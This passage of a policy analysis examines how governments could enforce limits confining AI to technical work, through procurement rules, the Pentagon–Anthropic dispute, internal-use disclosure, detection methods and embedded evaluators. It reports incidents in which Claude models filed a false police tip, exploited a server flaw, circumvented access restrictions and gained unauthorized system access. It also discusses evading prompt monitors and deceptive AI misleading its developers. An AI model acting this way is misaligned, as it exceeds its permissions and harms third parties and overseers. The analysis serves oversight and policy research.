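Scher and Thiergart propose to restore the obstacle by dividing data centers into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips could exchange data quickly within a pod but only slowly with the outside, so many pods could not efficiently train one model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the proposal targets the largest training runs and would suit a technical-domain mandate badly. Scher and Thiergart chose the restriction so that pods could still answer users in text, and such pods could therefore run companion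 chatbots. A single pod of 128 H100s, working alone at 40 percent of peak speed, could also train a model the size of Llama 2 in a little over six months.

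## Government purchasing rules

A government can favor technical AI by refusing to buy other kinds, without licensing or banning anything. Because it sets its conditions as a customer, a developer that rejects them gives up government business but can still sell to everyone else.

A government can attach conditions to the system it buys or to the supplier's whole business. For example, the Department of Energy might order a model for reactor simulations and require the developer to train it only on physics data. That condition would not affect the developer's other products. A condition on the whole business might bar federal contracts with any company that offers a companion chatbot to anyone.

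The government can also gather evidence more easily as a buyer. A prosecutor needs legal grounds to demand a firm's training records, but a government buyer can ask for them and buy elsewhere if the answer is unsatisfactory, which puts the burden of proof on the seller.

### How US agencies buy AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, has issued two main memoranda on buying AI. One of them, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers AI purchases in general. It deals with monitoring a system's performance, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and closing out a contract, according to Digital Government Hub's short summary, *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

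The second memorandum, M-26-04, is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. New contracts must include terms on both principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, before any extension. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) shows that the department was applying the memorandum to its purchases in May 2026.

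A condition limiting AI to technical domains could use the same procedure, though neither principle concerns confining AI to science. The table lists what vendors disclose under M-26-04 and what a buyer of technical AI could learn from those disclosures.

| What the vendor provides | When | What it could show about a technical model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Its stated purpose |
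| Summary "cards" on the model, system or data | Always | An outline of its training, and its test scores |
| Tutorials and guides | Always | The uses the vendor encourages |
| A channel for users' complaints | Always | Off-topic answers that users notice |
| Details of training, standing instructions and filters | If the agency asks | Whether its limits come from training or from a filter |
| Test results and methods | If the agency asks | How thoroughly the vendor looked for forbidden abilities |
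| Changes by a company other than the developer | If the agency asks | Whether a reseller has altered the original model |

These documents would be enough to enforce a definition based on stated purpose. They are weaker evidence of what a model learned, since the vendor or developer writes them. OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency that wanted to verify a training transcript, as Choi and colleagues propose, would have to ask for much more. If it bought from a reseller, it might not get that information, which OMB notes depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

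Agencies can also run their own tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's practice. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Anthropic's model Claude, it and outside cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not supervise the evaluation. Such tests could reveal that a supposedly technical model gives relationship advice, but they could not prove that a model is unable to give it.

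If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. OMB tells agencies to support this by stating in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. A contract restricting AI to technical domains could treat a false statement about training data the same way.

M-26-04 has several gaps that a technical-domain rule would need to close. It does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. Its requirements are optional for models that agencies get under free, open-source licenses. It also leaves out AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally for administrative work.

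### Section 889 and Chinese equipment

Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act sets a condition on a federal supplier's whole business. It covers certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The law has barred federal agencies from buying this equipment since August 2019. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even outside federal work. A furniture maker that sells desks to the Army could lose that contract because it uses a Huawei router to run the network in a showroom for private customers.

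The law relies mainly on companies to check themselves:

1. The company makes a "reasonable inquiry" into what equipment it uses. This means looking at the information it already has, and does not require an audit.
2. It states in the government's vendor database, or in its offer, whether it uses the banned equipment.
3. If it discovers such equipment during the contract, it must report this within one business day and send further details within ten more.

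The main deterrent to lying is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. In Becker's terms, the triple damages raise the penalty, and the employees' share raises the probability of detection. But a company that makes only a modest inquiry may honestly report that it found nothing.

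Checking would be harder for AI because a technical-domain condition would cover a category of software whose boundaries are disputed, whereas an office manager can identify a Huawei router from its label. If the condition applied to every contractor, the furniture maker would have to find out whether its customer-service software contains a language model and whether anyone in marketing uses a chatbot.

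A condition that applied only to AI developers would be easier to check, since their products are public, but developers could avoid it by reorganizing. The regulations that took effect in 2020 apply the ban on use to the company that signs the contract, not to its affiliates or subcontractors. Under a similar AI rule, a developer could move its general assistant to one affiliate and sell technical models to the government through another.

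A federal court in Texas rejected Huawei's constitutional challenge to Section 889 in 2020. A similar rule against conversational AI would also be harder to defend, because it is closer to a restriction on speech than a ban on routers is. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), a case about grants, the Supreme Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that control a recipient's speech outside the program. A rule against supplying companion chatbots to private customers could be an unconstitutional condition of the second kind, if courts treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

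### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how far a buyer and a seller of AI can restrict each other. Anthropic, the seller, wanted limits that the Pentagon wanted removed.

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms permitted some uses that Anthropic's commercial terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

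On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Like Section 889, his ban reached beyond federal work, but Congress had not authorized it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

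Courts have treated the two designations differently. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the one made under the narrower law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She also ruled against the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the orders agencies had issued to carry out the president's directive. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts.

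On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

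On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was ongoing in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely as of November 20 because the full court had reversed similar rulings before. Until a court changes the result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models.

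The case also shows that a seller can do little to enforce its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. A developer that sold a general-purpose model to a government for technical work only would be in the same position. It could refuse to sell the next version, or train the model to decline some requests. For example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

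The two courts also differed on how much a buyer has to prove. Judge Lin noted that the government never explained why testing each version before use would not reveal hidden biases. The appeals court's majority stressed that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without investigating each possible use of Claude. If that reasoning is upheld, a government that doubts whether a model is limited to technical domains could probably exclude it from sensitive systems with fairly little evidence.

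But a government can also use its purchasing power to remove safeguards. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a military supplier cannot expect a private veto over lawful operations. That is a reasonable argument about who should direct a war. It also shows that purchasing is an unreliable way to restrict AI, because the government can drop any restriction that interferes with its own work.

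### How much leverage the government has

The leverage depends on what a supplier would lose by walking away. If B is the yearly profit from federal business and K is the yearly cost of meeting the condition, a firm that cares only about money accepts when

B > K

Direct federal spending is small relative to the leading developers' revenue. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and OpenAI won a Pentagon contract with the same ceiling. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount of OpenAI's contract in 2025, that would have been about 1.5 percent of the company's roughly $13 billion in revenue that year, and OpenAI has grown considerably since.

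Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted about $675 million in funds committed to AI contracts across the whole government in the year to August 2023. That total, which covered every kind of AI and many suppliers, equals about 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The comparison is rough because government spending has probably risen a lot since then.

Some government-wide deals brought developers almost no revenue, so they would lose little income if the government canceled them. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic also charged $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. These prices suggest that developers value federal customers for other reasons, presumably including prestige and the hope of selling at full price later. A government could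 use these motives as leverage, but they are hard to quantify.

Business with defense contractors is worth far more to Anthropic than its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic told the California court that if the government's measures took effect again, its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent. It estimated the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it.

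Even the threat of losing all business with federal agencies and their contractors might not persuade a leading developer to give up human-facing AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer makes an annual profit of $100 million from federal business, $1 billion from federal contractors and $5 billion from selling its general assistant to everyone else. If a separate technical model costs $30 million a year to maintain, the developer will build one to keep the federal business. But it will not close the assistant, because that would cost $5 billion to save $1.1 billion. A condition on its whole business would therefore lead it to leave the federal market and keep selling the assistant.

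A small company that makes only protein models, by contrast, has no assistant to give up. It could accept either kind of condition and lose almost nothing, and it might welcome seeing larger competitors drop out.

### A technical edition for the government

If a condition applies only to the system the government buys, a developer can meet it by making a separate edition for the government. For example, it might train a model on simulations, code and formal proofs, sell that model to the Department of Energy and keep selling its general assistant to the public. It would not have to relabel or conceal anything, because the condition never covered the assistant. Claude Gov already existed alongside a commercial version, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun using models that developers tuned for military work.

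A vendor could make a cheaper edition by adding a filter to its general assistant that blocks non-technical questions. A contract that specifies only which questions the product may answer might allow this, but one that specifies the training data would not.

The more demanding contract would still give developers a paying customer for technical models, and agencies could use it to test ways of verifying training data before a legislature made them compulsory for everyone. The government could also pay for the permitted datasets and let other buyers use them. But none of this would reduce the number of people talking to the general assistant, or the information about them in the model behind it.

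Agencies would also need exceptions, because much of their work involves the public. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could not use a model limited to physics to answer veterans' letters. An agency that buys only technical models may still receive work that a general assistant helped to produce. If it hires a consulting firm to study a bridge, the firm's engineers might do the calculations themselves and have a chatbot write the report. The agency would be buying a study rather than an AI system, and a rule with OMB's exception for incidental use might not cover the chatbot.

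## Use inside the developer

A developer that sells the government a technical edition can keep a general-purpose model for its own staff. The product bans and licenses described earlier would mostly not cover that model. New York exempts a business's internal systems, China's Measures apply only to services offered to the public, and no official can make a test purchase of something that isn't for sale. A technical-domain mandate would have the same gap if it took effect only when a firm sold a model or made it available to the public.

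The gap matters less for consumer protection than for the danger that STEM AI was meant to address. A lonely teenager cannot become attached to a chatbot that never leaves the company. But a deceptive AI system would first have to deceive its own developers, because they decide whether to change it, release it or shut it down. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that build them before anyone else can use them. A rule that applies only from release may therefore miss the riskiest period. Companies already use unreleased models for important work, such as Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

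### What the firm gains

The largest gain is probably faster research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Even at 1.3 times, a year of work would produce almost 16 months of progress at the earlier pace, which is a lot for a firm to give up while its rivals continue to use AI this way.

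AI research is a kind of engineering, so a definition based on stated purpose would let a firm use a general-purpose model in-house to write training code. Under a definition based on ability or training data, the firm would have to do its research with a confined model.

A developer can also use a general-purpose model for strategy without any customer seeing it. The model could predict how a regulator will react to a filing, plan a negotiation with a supplier, or help staff rehearse arguments for persuading legislators to repeal the mandate.

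The firm also gains a product that it can release as soon as the rule lapses. Suppose its executives see a 30 percent chance that the legislature will repeal the mandate within two years, and think a general assistant ready on the first day would be worth $1 billion. With these invented figures, the stored model is worth $300 million on average, three times the $100 million penalty in the earlier example. A mandate with an expiry date would give firms a stronger incentive to keep such a model, since they would all know when to have it ready. Storing the weights also requires no AI chips, so a regulator monitoring data centers would not detect it.

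### In-house use under EU law

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development and prototyping before release. But the European Commission considers that a firm has placed a model on the market, even without selling it to anyone, if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

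The table applies those two conditions to some invented cases.

| In-house use of a general-purpose model | Does it count as placing the model on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for jobs in Dublin | Yes, because it affects their rights |
| Running fraud checks that a payment service cannot operate without | Yes, because the service depends on it |
| Planning a contract negotiation | Probably not |
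| Writing code to train the next model | Unclear, since this is research that leads to a product |

The last two rows contain the uses that would worry STEM AI's proponents most. The word "essential" also lets a firm argue that its employees could do the same work without the model, only more slowly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list ambiguous scope among the gaps that could let in-house systems escape US and EU rules. They also identify a problem with checks made at a single point in time, which suit a product with a release date better than a model that its developer may alter every week.

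The EU does have one rule that can take effect before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this notice could arrive while the model is still in training. But the duty falls on providers, meaning firms that place models on the EU market, and a developer that intended to use its model only internally could argue that it is not a provider.

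### What California requires

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A company's published safety framework must cover models that only its employees use, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Before using a frontier model extensively in-house, the company must describe its risk assessments and safeguards in the framework and explain why it considers them adequate. It must also address the risk that a model will get around internal oversight. It has to send periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use to a state agency, which ZwillGen, a law firm, identifies as the Office of Emergency Services.

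The public does not see these assessments. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that exempted them from public disclosure and left the office with confidential summaries. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for a company whose in-house model may be worth hundreds of millions.

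The law also covers only very large harms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a model helping its developer mislead a regulator would normally fall well below that, so the assessment would not have to mention it. A technical-domain mandate would need to require firms to disclose which models they run in-house, what data they trained them on, and which employees use them. A false statement about any of these would be easier to prove than a mistaken estimate of risk.

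In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while empowering public bodies to check what they say. A year after the law passed, the report still treats some basic matters as choices for early implementation, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

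The arrangement is therefore further along on trust than on verification. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced the new program's first two science advisors, one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at the Department of Technology. One contributor to the Carnegie report has also moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The state may well have other specialists, but confidential summaries are useful only if someone who reads them can recognize a weak one.

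Some federal proposals would not cover in-house models at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticizes one Senate bill for requiring no disclosure before a company starts training a system or uses it internally. ARI, an advocacy group, wants developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far they have automated their own research. Under its plan, the government could also go to court to block a system's internal use.

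### What a firm may not notice

A reporting duty works only if the firm knows what its models are doing. In 2026, Anthropic sometimes took months to find problems, even though it was looking for them and publishing what it found.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

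Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes other cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, which seems right for the tip that was caught by a spam filter.

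The 81 days include the time taken both to discover the tip and to report it. An incident from January 2026 is clearer evidence of late discovery. During a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says Anthropic, its publisher, scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three, but the scan missed the set containing this one. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

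These incidents were accidents, so they reveal little about how a firm that deliberately runs a forbidden model would behave. But they do suggest that an honest report may be incomplete, especially if one team uses a general-purpose model in ways that managers never hear about. The January case also slightly supports using outside evaluators, since Anthropic found transcripts that its own search had missed while preparing files for one.

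### Ways to detect a hidden model

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 methods governments could use to check compliance with an international halt to advanced AI research. A technical-domain mandate would restrict a kind of model instead of research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data, to prevent AI that can do AI research, whereas a technical-domain mandate would allow a model trained only on code. Most of the 28 methods could still help find a forbidden model inside a developer.

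*Resident auditors* would work full-time inside a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI developer could ask an engineer which model wrote a piece of code, or why a group of chips was in use all weekend. The comparison with nuclear power is limited because an employee can copy a model's weights to another building overnight, which can't be done with a reactor.

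*Whistleblower rewards* would pay employees who report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million, the same percentages would yield at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career.

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. If n people know about a forbidden model, and each has an independent chance w of reporting it within a year, the probability of at least one report is

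1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

With w at 1 percent, five people give a probability of about 5 percent, the same as the invented figure for in-house use in the earlier example. With 69 people, it reaches 50 percent. A general-purpose model is worth most when many employees use it, so the most profitable violations should also be the hardest to keep secret. In practice the chances are not independent, because a firm would choose people it trusted. Employees also have to know that the model is illegal, and they may not if managers call it a coding tool. Scher notes that if AI systems do the work instead, they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal objections.

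*Code review* would use an AI program to screen a firm's code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors need not read the firm's secrets. Scher sees two difficulties: proving that the review happens every time and ensuring that nobody can trick the reviewing program. A technical-domain mandate adds a third difficulty. A protein model and a language model can use nearly the same training code, so the reviewer would also have to examine the data.

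*Monitoring what people ask a model to do* fits a mandate better. A classifier would read prompts, the model's use of other software, and its answers. Many AI companies already run classifiers to catch prohibited uses. An inspector who knows nothing about how the model works could still see that a request to predict how a union will respond to layoffs is not engineering. But staff could disguise requests, much as Lei and colleagues disguised off-topic questions in their tests. The classifier would also show only how people use the model, not what it can do.

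Scher's other suggestions are less useful here. Several employees from different divisions could sign statements that no forbidden project exists, which would take little effort but would not stop a capable cheat. Inspectors could demand meeting notes and computing records, or get a search warrant if they suspected a violation. Scher also lists polygraphs but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability.

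Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for secret projects, and prefers automated review of code and prompts for organizations that inspectors already know about. Scher warns that governments could misuse such methods for surveillance or political repression. An employer may already read what its staff type into a chatbot, but giving the government the same access is a much larger intrusion. A mandate would need strict limits on what inspectors could keep.

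### Eight chips

All the automated methods depend on knowing where the chips are, and some important work needs very few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the technical innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with computing capacity equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would do that much computation in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

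Inspectors would find it easier to detect a firm training a model from scratch than one altering a permitted model. Training a model the size of Llama 2 would take eight H100s more than eight years, so a firm would need a larger cluster, which is easier to find. Altering a permitted model takes far less computation. By the usual formula, the fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same eight chips could do in about an hour. A firm could therefore buy or train a permitted model openly and then teach it about people on hardware that no inspector would notice, though teaching it well might take much more text than the attack used.

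Inspectors still have a chance to detect AI research when developers test it at large scale. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need more chips to test them. This makes ambitious research easier to detect, but it helps much less with a company that is content with a modest in-house model for planning its sales.

### Evaluators who already work inside companies

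Some developers have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving METR staff access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

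The arrangements differ in how much control the company keeps over what evaluators publish.

| Evaluators | Basis for their access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Voluntary agreements with less access | Evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
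| The four groups at OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Federal law, if Congress passes it | Depends on the final text |

The power to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR published its findings on the pace of Anthropic's research on November 5, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the support for METR's conclusion on trust.

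Even so, METR told the public more than Anthropic had about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a company report from August. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version was not exactly false, but readers could not tell what it left out without also seeing the private one.

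Redaction would be a smaller problem for a technical-domain mandate. An evaluator could answer the main question, whether the firm runs a model trained on human writing, without publishing the dataset or the code. The agreed scope would matter more, because a firm that decides which projects evaluators may examine can leave out the one that breaks the rule. The evaluators may then truthfully report that they found no violation.

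SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of the company's models. The social ties are a fair reason for caution, but METR published an unflattering comparison, which is some evidence of independence.

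The objection about staffing is harder to answer. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to that assessment for eleven weeks. If they had only read transcripts, at an assumed 200 a day each, they would have covered about one in every 17,000 of the transcripts Anthropic later searched for incidents. Human evaluators can interview staff and follow up on anything that looks odd, but only software can review material on that scale, and the company currently supplies most of that software.

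Gyges is also right about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors are backed by a government agency, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. Ending the arrangement would be embarrassing, which gives METR some influence over a company that values its reputation for safety. A company planning to break a mandate could decline to invite evaluators in.

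The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators a legal right to work inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's article on the competing bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026, and were still drafting the full text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Like the MONITOR Act, the bill targets dangerous capabilities and would not confine AI to technical work.

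Government evaluators would be independent of the company but perhaps not of the administration. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. The SAFE AI Act would put the new regulator in the same department. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer would have some reason to fear evaluators who answered to the White House. Congress could reduce that risk by having the evaluators also report to its committees, and by requiring a court order before the government uses what they learn for anything but enforcing the mandate.

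## Combining the levers

None of the five levers works well enough alone. Inspectors with a legal right to enter an AI company, for example, still need rules to enforce. Two detailed proposals combine several levers to stop companies from building AI that nobody can control, but neither would confine AI to technical work.

### Aguirre's package

Aguirre combines limits on computing power with licensing and liability. Companies operating in the United States would register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, unless an international agreement lifted the caps. 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take more than nine months to reach the training cap.

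Aguirre calls such caps "a somewhat blunt tool" and would sort systems below them by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

| System | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
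| Strong in two | Registration | Approved evidence of safety and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety plan | Stricter evidence of safety, plus controls such as a permanent off-switch |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre considers GPT-4 strong only in generality, and gives AlphaFold as an example of strong intelligence without generality. Both presumably belong in the same tier, although GPT-4 converses with people and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes.

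Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would also face *strict liability*, meaning they would pay for any harm the system does even if they were careful. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre expects liability to work sooner than regulation, noting that the EU's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed.

A *safe harbor* offers lighter rules or liability to developers who show that they meet stated conditions. Here, it would return a developer to ordinary fault-based liability if the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe, or that it used little computing power. The last condition is the easiest to meet, because the developer only has to supply credible estimates of its compute. The threshold would be at most a tenth of the caps, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP,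 more than a hundred times the compute used to train Llama 2. A companion chatbot could qualify this way, or as weak or passive, however good it was at predicting people.

To turn this package into a technical-domain mandate, a legislature would have to make human modeling a separate trigger and close those routes to systems that model humans. It would also have to prohibit such systems, since a rich company might prefer to accept the liability.

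Aguirre's method of counting compute would be worth keeping, because a model's total includes the compute behind any other model whose output it learned from. But the method doesn't count the compute behind output that a person has significantly changed. A company might therefore pay people to edit a large model's answers, then argue about what "significantly" means.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

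*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data in advance and get written approval from inspectors from both countries. Smaller runs would need no approval.

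Countries would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Better training methods would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power, and more efficient chips would make a data center easier to hide because they would use less electricity. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum, and inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours.

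Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling, would be "permitted and encouraged". Although this resembles a technical-domain mandate, the training limits would not be based on domain. A new protein model the size of ESM3 would exceed the ban's compute threshold by 7 percent and need a special exemption, which the coalition's technical body could grant for uses such as medical technology. Inspectors could approve a new language model the size of Llama 2 without an exemption. A chatbot with a billion parameters, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of human conversation, would use just under 10²² FLOP and need no approval.

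Scher and colleagues also want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, so companies could keep running the versions of ChatGPT and similar services they already had. They thought this was acceptable because it wasn't obvious that the models of August 2025 could contribute much to building superintelligence. METR estimates that AI has since caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement, which makes that assumption much less safe.

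The most useful part of the agreement for a technical-domain mandate is the advance review of training data. Under the agreement, developers could use only training techniques on an approved list, and a mandate could add a list of approved data. The mandate would also need two rules that the agreement lacks, one for chatbots trained with less than 10²² FLOP and another to end human-facing uses of existing models.

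### What a safe harbor could require

A safe harbor requires the developer to prove that its system is narrow, so calling a chatbot an engineering tool does not qualify it. The details of the safe harbor determine how much the developer gains and who bears the risk of a mistake.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes protecting developers from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing a model. A legislature could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. It could also have courts presume that the developer is not liable, though that would return the burden of proof to the victim. Under this framework, developers stay liable for harm from their own use of a model. A technical-domain mandate should keep that liability, so that approval of a product does not protect undisclosed internal use.

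*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors for companies that look for their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. A safe harbor would suit a developer that finds thousands of private emails in a dataset it bought as physics simulations. If reporting the emails brought the full penalty, developers would have a reason not to check their datasets.

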